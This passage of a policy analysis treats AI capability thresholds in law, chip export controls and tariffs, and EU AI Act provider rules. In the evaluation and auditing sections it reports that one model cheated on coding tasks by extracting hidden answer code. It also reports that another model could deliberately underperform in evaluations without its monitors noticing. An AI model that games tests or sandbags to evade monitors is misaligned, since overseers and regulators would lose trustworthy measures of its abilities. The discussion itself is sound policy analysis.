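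The two definitions can also give different results when few people can use the most capable model. Suppose that a year ago the best publicly available model scored 70 and a company had an unreleased model that scored 85. A new model now scores 75. It is a frontier model under the Forum's definition, which compares it only with widely deployed models. It is also one under the auditing definition, unless the unreleased model counts as the best performance of a year ago, in which case the new model is more than a year behind.

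Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a time lag makes coverage depend on the speed of progress. If the best score rises from 60 to 90 in a year, the definition covers models across a range of 30 points. If it rises from 60 to 62, the range is two points and few models may qualify. All companies' models would be frontier models under the auditing definition if progress stopped and every company caught up with the leader, because none would be behind. But a new model would then fall outside the Forum's definition, because it would not outperform the year-old models.

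A lag also requires year-old results, so a regulator that replaced its benchmarks every six months, as the European study recommends, would have to test old models again on the new ones. A definition based on general ability also misses a specialised model, such as one trained on biological data, that is dangerous in one field and poor at everything else. For such cases, Brundage and colleagues suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks and covering any model that meets at least one of them.

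### One model, two harnesses

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes the questions to the model, returns the answers, and determines what the model can remember between steps. The choice of harness can matter more than the pass mark, as it did when the ARC Prize organisation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

The test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it, and people can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model keep only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations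 so that the model can continue them. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A law that covered any model scoring 80% or more would exempt Astra at every reasoning effort setting on the Standard harness and cover it at every setting on the Provider Adapter. With a threshold of 50%, coverage would also depend on reasoning effort, because on the Standard harness Astra would be covered at the three highest settings and exempt at the rest.

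Neither harness is simply the correct one, but a law that compares models with one another, as "match or exceed" does, needs the same conditions for all of them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The second figure came from the Standard harness, on which Astra's best score was 62.7%. The restrictions had also lowered Sol's score. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a large improvement for Sol from retaining its reasoning and compressing conversations.

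A law about danger should probably require testing with the harness that gets the most out of a model, because a criminal would use that harness. If customers can buy Astra with its memory features switched on, a score obtained without them understates what those customers can do. Without this requirement, a provider could advertise the higher score and give the regulator the lower one. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the regulator's result should prevail if the regulator gets much better performance with the methods the provider says it used. That rule would correct a low score from a provider that ran the test badly, but not one that resulted from following official instructions that were too restrictive.

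Cost is another obstacle. Astra's best runs cost about $26,000 on the Standard harness and about $19,000 on the Provider Adapter. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest a rough limit of $1,000 for a benchmark that providers must run. If the full test costs more, they would have the regulator pick a smaller set of questions.

### When the model cheats

Scoring rules can change the outcome just as much. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. METR estimates this by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

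Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its usual harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the result with cheating counted as success and with those attempts left out. The last two columns below apply hypothetical thresholds of 24 and 100 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Covered at 24 hours? | Covered at 100 hours? |
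|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | No | No |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | Yes | No |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes | Yes |

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, but a legislature would still have to choose how to count cheating, and no option is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the law is about skill at software development. But a model that can find and extract a hidden answer has shown some skill at getting around restrictions, which matters in a law about hacking or loss of control. Counting cheating as failure also creates an odd incentive, because a model that often cheats on long tasks could stay below the threshold even if it could do them without cheating.

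The sixth question in the list, how to treat an unclear result, matters here because the confidence intervals in the first two rows both include a pass mark of 24 hours. A law that covered a model only when the whole interval was above 24 hours would exempt Sol in both cases, while a law that covered a model unless the whole interval was below 24 hours would cover Sol in both. The outcome would depend on which rule the law used, not on whether METR counted the cheating as failure or left it out.

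METR still concluded, from other evidence, that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had shared further benchmark results, which, together with the long-term trend, suggested that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

### The levels companies set for themselves

That level comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for abilities that could cause severe harm. A "High" capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a "Critical" one could introduce unprecedented ways. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

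On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was Critical. Without waiting for a firm answer or classifying Astra as Critical, it tightened security, monitored all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal uses that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

OpenAI applied the label on 1 September, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out some of the evidence. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data. So it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than Sol on this test and also used two previously unknown flaws.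 In separate assessments led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

The definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", and OpenAI's public account describes only a few. A company that wanted to avoid the label could have argued that these were too few to qualify. OpenAI read its own definition broadly, but a legal definition has to work even when a company prefers a narrow reading.

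Despite the label, OpenAI began to release Astra two days later with stronger safeguards, and it limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. For everyone else, the safeguards may pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If a company wrongly classified a model as Critical, its customers would face these interruptions for no benefit.

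A company can also rewrite its own thresholds. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, notes that the revision reduced the number of levels from four, ranging from Low to Critical, to two. It also moved the risk of AI persuasion to other company policies. Another commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticizes the new text for giving no details of the capability tests and not yet specifying what the company would do at the Critical level. Companies also use different scales. Anthropic's levels for chemical and biological weapons are called CB-1 and CB-2, so a law that used the word "critical" would have to define it before it could apply to them.

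New York's RAISE Act uses compute to determine which models it covers, and only then relies on the thresholds in large developers' own frameworks. California's SB 53 works similarly. OpenAI could therefore redefine "Critical" without changing whether either law covers Astra, though the new definition would change how the company assesses the model. Article 51 of the EU AI Act doesn't refer to levels that companies define. But the Commission must consider the results of capability tests when it decides whether to designate a model, so a company's finding that a model is Critical would be useful evidence.

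### Who checks the result

A developer that tests its own model has a reason to find that the model falls below the threshold. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure this puts on safety staff, who may have to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a release date. The European study is more optimistic about self-assessment because companies use benchmarks to advertise their models, so a deliberately low score would make a provider's product look poor to customers. That deterrent is fairly strong for tests of mathematics or programming, but much weaker for tests of help with biological weapons, since few customers would choose a model for a high score on those.

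Outside evaluators can check some of this. METR had access to a version of Sol without safeguards and to its unedited reasoning, and reached its own view of OpenAI's self-improvement threshold. But it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR understood this review as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions because of it. OpenAI could still legally block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

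Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deeper access and more independence, and they propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential information and depend less on the company's statements. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception, but the technology and organisations for the top two levels don't exist yet. Several of the researchers work for organisations that test models, including METR, so they have an interest in more demand for audits. They are nevertheless candid that evaluators need companies' goodwill to get access to the next model, and that companies often pay for the work.

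Outside testers are also scarce. The paper estimates that specialised organisations employ only a few hundred people full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR has between 21 and 50 staff, and the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires signatories to have independent outside evaluations, but only if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and when the paper appeared in January 2026, Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed. If a law required every developer near a capability threshold to hire an outside tester, there would quickly be too few testers.

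Even an independent evaluator can be misled, because a model may do worse on a test than it could. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors in these tests, and Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules in other tests, so the finding is stronger evidence that Astra can do this than that it tends to. But an outside evaluator who saw only a low score could not tell whether the model was weak or underperforming on purpose. METR raises a similar concern that future models that appear to behave well may only have learned to evade detection. It says that checking for this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which ordinary tests before release don't provide.

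## Chip thresholds in export controls and tariffs

Chips are easier to measure than models because laboratories can test them and manufacturers publish their top speeds. Chip rules also show how companies respond once a government publishes a threshold. The United States used computing speed to decide which computers needed an export licence decades before it regulated AI.

### Computers that kept passing the limit

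In the 1990s the US government set these limits in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A company needed a licence to sell a computer above the limit to a country such as China or Russia. The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in seven revisions between 1993 and January 2002, according to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

| Date | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
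|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Ordinary computers kept reaching the limits because processors got faster and manufacturers put more of them into one machine. The government based the 2002 figure on a business server with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors. That works out at about 5,900 MTOPS per processor, almost three times the 1996 military limit for a whole computer.

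Buyers could also link slower machines together. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers as a high-performance computer. The State Department thought clustering had made the controls ineffective, but a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 found that a cluster didn't match a single high-performance machine. Who was right probably depended on the task, since the machines in a cluster have to exchange data over slower connections.

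But computer makers sometimes overstated how obsolete the old limits were. In 1998 GAO concluded that China, Russia and India could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. Before the 2002 increase, industry representatives told officials that 32-processor Itanium servers would be widely available early that year. The President's report to Congress named ten companies that would make them, but GAO contacted the companies and found that only Unisys was making them.

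The law also required the President to assess what military uses the faster computers might have and how those uses would affect national security. GAO found that his report did neither adequately. The government was raising the limit mainly to match the computers it expected to be on sale. This spared companies from applying for licences for ordinary servers, but it did not establish whether the newly exempt computers were harmless.

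By then the unit was out of date too. MTOPS described a machine's theoretical speed, and GAO had pointed out earlier that a higher figure didn't guarantee better performance on a particular job. In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, agreed on a new formula. The United States adopted it in April 2006 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

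The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts floating-point operations on numbers at least 64 bits long and weights them by the type of processor. A trillion such operations a second counts as 0.9 "weighted teraflops" on a vector processor, a type common in scientific supercomputers, but only 0.3 on an ordinary one. A machine built from ordinary processors could therefore be three times as fast as a vector machine before reaching the same limit. The new formula did not settle the limit's purpose, and that June GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found that the President had not fully addressed the legal requirements.

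### The 2022 rule and the A800

A measure based on 64-bit arithmetic suits AI chips poorly because they do most of their work on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a separate control for these chips. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, had to be at least 4,800, and its interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it can exchange data with other chips, had to be at least 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s). Interconnect bandwidth matters for training because developers spread large models across thousands of chips, which constantly share results.

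Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 312 × 16 is 4,992. With an interconnect bandwidth of 600 GB/s, the chip met both conditions. Nvidia could avoid the rule by reducing either figure, so it kept the arithmetic speed, cut the interconnect bandwidth to 400 GB/s and sold the result in China as the A800. It modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800, cutting the bandwidth from 900 to 400 GB/s.

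DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. The H800's slower interconnect may have made the work harder, but it didn't stop a Chinese company from training a leading open model.

### TPP and performance density

The bureau closed this gap in October 2023. The new rule dropped interconnect bandwidth and added a measure called performance density, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). It kept the 4,800 limit on speed, now called total processing performance (TPP):

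TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula doubles MacTOPS because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the advertised speed. An exporter adds up the results for all the processing units on the chip and uses the number format that gives the highest TPP. The exporter doesn't count the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros.

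The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16, or 15,824. It is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, but the bit length is halved, so the TPP stays almost the same. The AI Act's training threshold does not correct for shorter number formats in this way.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the silicon that does the processing. The H100's area is 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. The bureau added this measure to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". If Nvidia divided the H100 into four separate chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956, below 4,800, but the density would still be about 19.4 because each would also have a quarter of the area. To lower the density, Nvidia would have to get less performance from each square millimetre, which wastes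 expensive silicon.

The 2023 rule used these measures to define two groups of chips. According to Mondaq's *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules, Export Controls For Advanced Computing* (2023), 3A090.a covers the most powerful data-centre chips, and 3A090.b covers less powerful ones that can still train large AI systems. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after this rule. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 2,368. It has the same area as the H100, which gives it a density of 2.9.

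| Group | TPP | Performance density | Does it cover the H20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any | No, TPP too low |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | No, density too low |
| 3A090.b | From 2,400 to below 4,800 | From 1.6 to below 5.92 | No, TPP too low by 32 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | From 3.2 to below 5.92 | No, density too low |

The H100 meets the first two tests. The H20 meets none of the four, but it would have met the third if it had performed 150 trillion operations a second instead of 148. Nvidia evidently designed it around the published thresholds.

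### What the H20 kept

The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, but the 2023 rule did not limit memory bandwidth and no longer limited interconnect speed. Nvidia gave the H20 about 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, compared with 3,350 for the H100, and restored the full 900 GB/s interconnect. A chip generating a model's answer has to keep reading the model's parameters from memory, so memory bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 was therefore much weaker than the H100 for training but could be good at running finished models, including reasoning models that generate long answers.

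In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence for China, even though the chip complied with every published limit. It extended the requirement to any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, but did not change the published TPP limits. Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and orders. That August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China as part of a deal to get licences, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*.

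### The H200 rule

In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee (JD Supra, 2026). Neither chip was weakened for the Chinese market. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and faster memory.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence, but officials now review applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The government chose this TPP limit to fit existing chips, unlike the earlier limit, which Nvidia designed the H20 to meet. The MI325X, for example, performs about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 20,900, less than half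 a percent below the new limit.

The bureau also made it hard to design a new chip for this rule. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, and the applicant has to explain any change in its specifications since launch. Before export, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The exporter must also certify that:

- the sale won't delay orders from US customers or divert factory capacity from them;
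- shipments of the product to China and Macau won't exceed half of those to US customers;
- the buyer will screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely.

The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. If a company applies to ship an H200 directly from a foreign factory to China, officials still presume that they will refuse the licence. To qualify for the easier review, the chips have to enter the United States first, where the government can charge a tariff on them.

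### Export-control numbers and customs headings

The definition of the American export-control number for chips, 3A090, includes performance limits, whereas the Harmonized System's customs headings for chips and computers have none. The 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. A related number, 4A090, covers computers that contain these chips.

A processor imported by itself normally falls under heading 85.42, for integrated circuits. A processor mounted on a circuit board for a computer often counts as a computer part, under subheading 8473.30. A complete AI server usually falls under heading 84.71, either as a processing unit (8471.50) or as another unit of a computer (8471.80). These classifications don't depend on speed, so a board with an H100 and one with an H20 can share a customs subheading, even though only the H100 needed a licence for export to China under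 the 2023 limits.

The White House proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (14 January 2026) uses both systems to define which products face a 25% tariff. A product is covered only if it falls under tariff codes 8471.50, 8471.80 or 8473.30 and is, or contains, a logic chip within set performance ranges. The chip must have either a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s, or a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and a memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s.

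| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within a tariff range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | No |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 | No, memory too slow |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes, the first |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes, the second |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | No, too fast |

The ranges are so narrow that they nearly amount to a list of two products, and Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* (2026) names the H200 and MI325X as chips the tariff covers. Unlike most thresholds, these ranges have upper limits, so the more powerful B200 is exempt. The list of covered tariff headings omits 85.42, so on a literal reading the tariff doesn't apply to an H200 processor that customs classifies there as a bare integrated circuit.

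### Exemptions and who pays

Even chips within the ranges are exempt if the importer brings them in for certain purposes:

- **Data centres** in the United States, if the facility needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI.
- **Repairs or replacements** carried out in the United States.
- **Research and development** in the United States.
- **Startups**, which the proclamation defines as "emerging growth companies". This is a term from securities law for companies with annual revenue below about $1.2 billion, so it includes some fairly large businesses.
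- **Consumer products** outside data centres, including gaming, workstations and cars.
- **Civilian industry** outside data centres, for example factory robots.
- **The public sector** in the United States.

The Secretary of Commerce can also exempt other uses that strengthen the American technology supply chain. The data-centre exemption has its own threshold, which favours large operators. A company that installs H200s in a new 150-megawatt facility pays no tariff on them, but in a 60-megawatt facility it would need another exemption to avoid the tariff.

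The importer owes the tariff on the value of the whole product. For a covered server that costs $300,000, the tariff is $75,000, even though part of the price is for the case, the memory and the power supply.

Because the exemptions cover most American uses, the tariff falls mainly on chips that are only passing through the United States. H200s bound for China have to enter the country, and none of the listed exemptions fits them. The proclamation also rules out drawback, the refund of duties on re-exported goods. The requirement to ship through the United States let the government collect the 25%, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The tariff on a $30,000 chip would be $7,500, which Nvidia could try to pass on to Chinese buyers or absorb by accepting a lower profit.

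The proclamation justifies the tariff by America's dependence on foreign chips, stating that the country fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. But most of the imports it depends on are exempt, so the tariff works better as a charge on sales to China than as an incentive to build American factories.

The Secretary of Commerce had to update the President on data-centre chips by 1 July 2026, after which the President could modify the tariff. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reports that no review had appeared by late August and that the exemption still stood. The administration has also planned a broader chip tariff with relief for companies that invest in American production. In November, according to the South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times* (2026), it left semiconductors out of new tariffs aimed at foreign overproduction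 because the existing chip tariff already covered them.

### From chips to computing access

Chinese companies can use chips without importing them by renting them in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 therefore applies TPP to data centres as well as single chips. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total.

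The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s or 5,000 H20s. At 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would take about 13 months to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations. The limit therefore makes frontier training slow but leaves room for smaller projects.

Data-centre operators could respond by dividing their chips among several buildings, so the rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads. If a data centre won't give its supplier enough information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows it needs a licence. Chips already installed can also come under the rule if the operator starts renting them to a covered company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

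It is less clear whether the 12 million limit applies to each customer or to all of them together. National Law Review describes access for "a company" based in a restricted country, while Legal 500 refers to "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese customers each rented 500 H100s, each would be under the limit, but their total would be more than six times the limit.

### Did the redesigned chips defeat the rules?

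A limit may be intended to make companies sell weaker products. Critics often call it a loophole when a company designs a product to stay just below the limit. Whether the product exploits a loophole or serves the limit's purpose depends on how much performance the buyer lost, and the answer is different for the H800 and the H20.

The rule mostly failed with the A800 and H800. It covered only chips that met both of two conditions, so Nvidia designed these chips to miss the one that mattered less to its customers. Buyers got the same arithmetic speed as the full versions offered, and a year later the government concluded that it had to change the rule.

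The H20 is better evidence that a limit worked, at least for training. The training run for Llama 3.1 405B, which would take Meta's H100s about 68 days at 40% utilisation, would take the same number of H20s about 450 days. A Chinese developer could make up the difference by using nearly seven times as many chips, but would have to buy, power and connect them. The limit did much less to restrict inference, the running of finished models, because it didn't cover memory speed. This omission mattered more as reasoning models made inference more important.

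The same limits could therefore work for training and fail for inference. The 2023 rule was also harder to avoid because it covered any chip that met at least one of its tests, whereas the 2022 rule covered only chips that met both of its conditions. California's vetoed SB 1047 shared the 2022 rule's weaker structure, since a model had to meet both a compute and a cost condition to be covered.

Allowing H200 sales is a different policy, because Nvidia didn't have to weaken the chip. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended it, saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that the sales would strengthen American technology. The H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). According to The News International's *US formally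 approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*, former White House official Saif Khan objected that the rule would allow about two million such chips into China, as much computing power as a typical leading American AI company owned. Under the 50% cap, China could receive that many only if American customers received about four million qualifying chips.

The number of chips that reached China depended on more than the two governments' published policies. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing restricted imports to encourage the use of domestic processors, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed H200s and related chips to China for the quarter ending in October, then stopped shipping them without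 explanation.

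## Which companies are covered

Export licence rules and tariffs apply to whoever exports or imports the chips. Responsibility for an AI model is harder to assign, because one company may train it, another fine-tune it, a third host it and a fourth sell an app that runs on it. The EU's AI Act places the main duties on the company that puts the model on the European market. The American state laws place them on the company that trained it, and the heavier duties apply only to developers with high revenue.

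### Providers in the EU

The Act calls the responsible company the provider, meaning whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. If a company commissions a model from a contractor and sells it under its own brand, the provider is therefore that company, not the contractor. If a developer uploads its model to a repository that another company runs, the developer is still the provider. For a model built by a consortium, the European Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, but it may treat the consortium itself as the provider instead.

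Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. Supply through downloads, cloud services, programming interfaces or phone apps counts. Internal use can count too, if a company relies on the model for processes that are essential to a service it sells or that affect people's rights. For example, a bank that trained its own general-purpose model could become a provider even if it used the model only to settle customers' complaints.

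The rules apply to providers wherever they are based, although a company outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative there first. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, into compliance. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

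A company that only builds a product on somebody else's model is usually not the model's provider. If a Dutch publisher puts a licensed model into a legal research tool, the publisher is the provider of the tool, and the developer remains the provider of the model. The law firm Slaughter and May thinks such a company is unlikely to have to comply with the rules for general-purpose models, though the rules for AI systems may still apply.

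### A developer that stays out of Europe

Suppose a Californian developer has never offered its model in Europe, but a Canadian company licenses the model, builds a translation app on it and sells the app in France. The European Commission then considers the model to be on the EU market and the Californian developer to be its provider. The developer can prevent this by excluding, "in a clear and unequivocal way", the model's distribution and use in the EU, including use inside other companies' products. If the Canadian company sells the app in France anyway, it becomes the model's provider. Orrick notes that the Commission added this scenario after the consultation.

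This rule makes some company responsible for every model, but it gives the duties to the company that knows least about the model. The Canadian company would have to document how the developer trained the model and summarise training data it has never seen. If the model had systemic risk, the company would also have to protect it against theft, even though the weights might be on the developer's servers. The rule probably works mainly as a deterrent, because a careful company would choose another model for its French app.

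The guidelines don't explain what makes an exclusion clear and unequivocal. A sentence in a licence might be enough, or the developer might also have to act when it learns that a licensee is selling in Europe. A developer that keeps collecting fees on those sales would have a weak case.

### What an open-source release excuses

Providers of open-source models don't have to write technical documentation for regulators, supply documentation to companies that build on the model or appoint a representative in the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, because publishing a model's parameters reveals little about its data. The exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk, so Meta must meet all of these requirements for Llama 3.1 405B while it stays in that class, even though anyone can download the model.

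The European Commission considers a model open source only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it for free. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires separate permission above a certain number of users, as Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 does above 700 million a month. Developers may still forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restriction is proportionate and doesn't discriminate.

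A provider can also lose the exemption by making money from access to the model. This happens if it charges companies but not universities, if users must buy support to get the model, or if the model is available only on the provider's own website, where users have to pay or see advertisements. Requiring users' personal data generally has the same effect, unless the provider uses the data solely to keep the model secure. Optional extras are allowed, so a start-up could give its model away and sell a premium version with more features.

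### The one-third rule

Many companies fine-tune models that others have trained. The Act doesn't specify when such a company, known as a downstream modifier, becomes a provider itself. The Commission considers it a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test in the Commission's guidelines is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

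The European Commission chose a relative threshold because the same fine-tuning job takes more compute on a larger model. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (C ≈ 6PD). Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so the rule in effect compares the amount of fine-tuning data with the amount of original training data. To reach a third of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, a modifier would have to train it on about 5.2 trillion more tokens. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are this large today and describes the test as primarily forward-looking.

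The test applies only to companies other than the original developer. Anything the original developer does to the model after the main training run begins counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. According to Orrick, a developer's own modifications could have created a new model under the draft.

The modifier can be hard to identify when a developer lets customers fine-tune its model remotely. The customer sends examples, while the developer runs the training and keeps the weights. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor, which would make the developer the modifier.

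A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its modification, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too, so the modifier also takes on the systemic-risk duties. The Commission justifies this by arguing that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk.

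### When the original compute is unknown

If a company that modifies a model can't be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the European Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead of a third of the original compute. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (a third of 10^25) if the original model has systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP (a third of 10^23) for other general-purpose models.

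Two companies that make the same modification could therefore have different duties. The first two rows below show a modification of 5 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. The other two show a modification of 10^23 FLOP to a model trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the training compute of DeepSeek-V3.

| Original training compute | Does the modifier know it? | Modification | Threshold | Is the modifier a provider? |
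|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | 5 × 10^24 | 1.27 × 10^25 | No |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | No | 5 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes, with systemic-risk duties |
| 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes | 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^24 | No |
| 3.3 × 10^24 | No | 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 | Yes |

In the first pair, the modification is only about 13% of the original compute. In practice, companies that modify Llama are in the first row, because Meta has published the model's size and the amount of training data, and anyone can multiply the two to estimate the original compute. A company that used the same compute to modify a model whose developer hasn't disclosed these figures would be in the second row.

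The gap between the two thresholds is even wider for the smaller model. The fallback, 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, is about 1/33 of the threshold based on a third of the model's true training compute. That much compute would have cost about $23,000 at the chip prices Clark assumed in 2024. The Commission expects the one-third rule to cover few companies, but this is much less likely to hold for modifiers that have to use the fallback.

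Modifiers have no clear right to the original model's compute figure, which determines their status. The European Commission says the documentation that providers keep for regulators includes the computational resources they used. It describes the documentation for companies that build on a model as covering intended tasks, technical specifications and training data, but doesn't mention compute. A modifier would be wise to ask for the figure in its contract, because for a model above the legal thresholds, the true figure always lets the modifier use more compute than the fallback does before its status changes.

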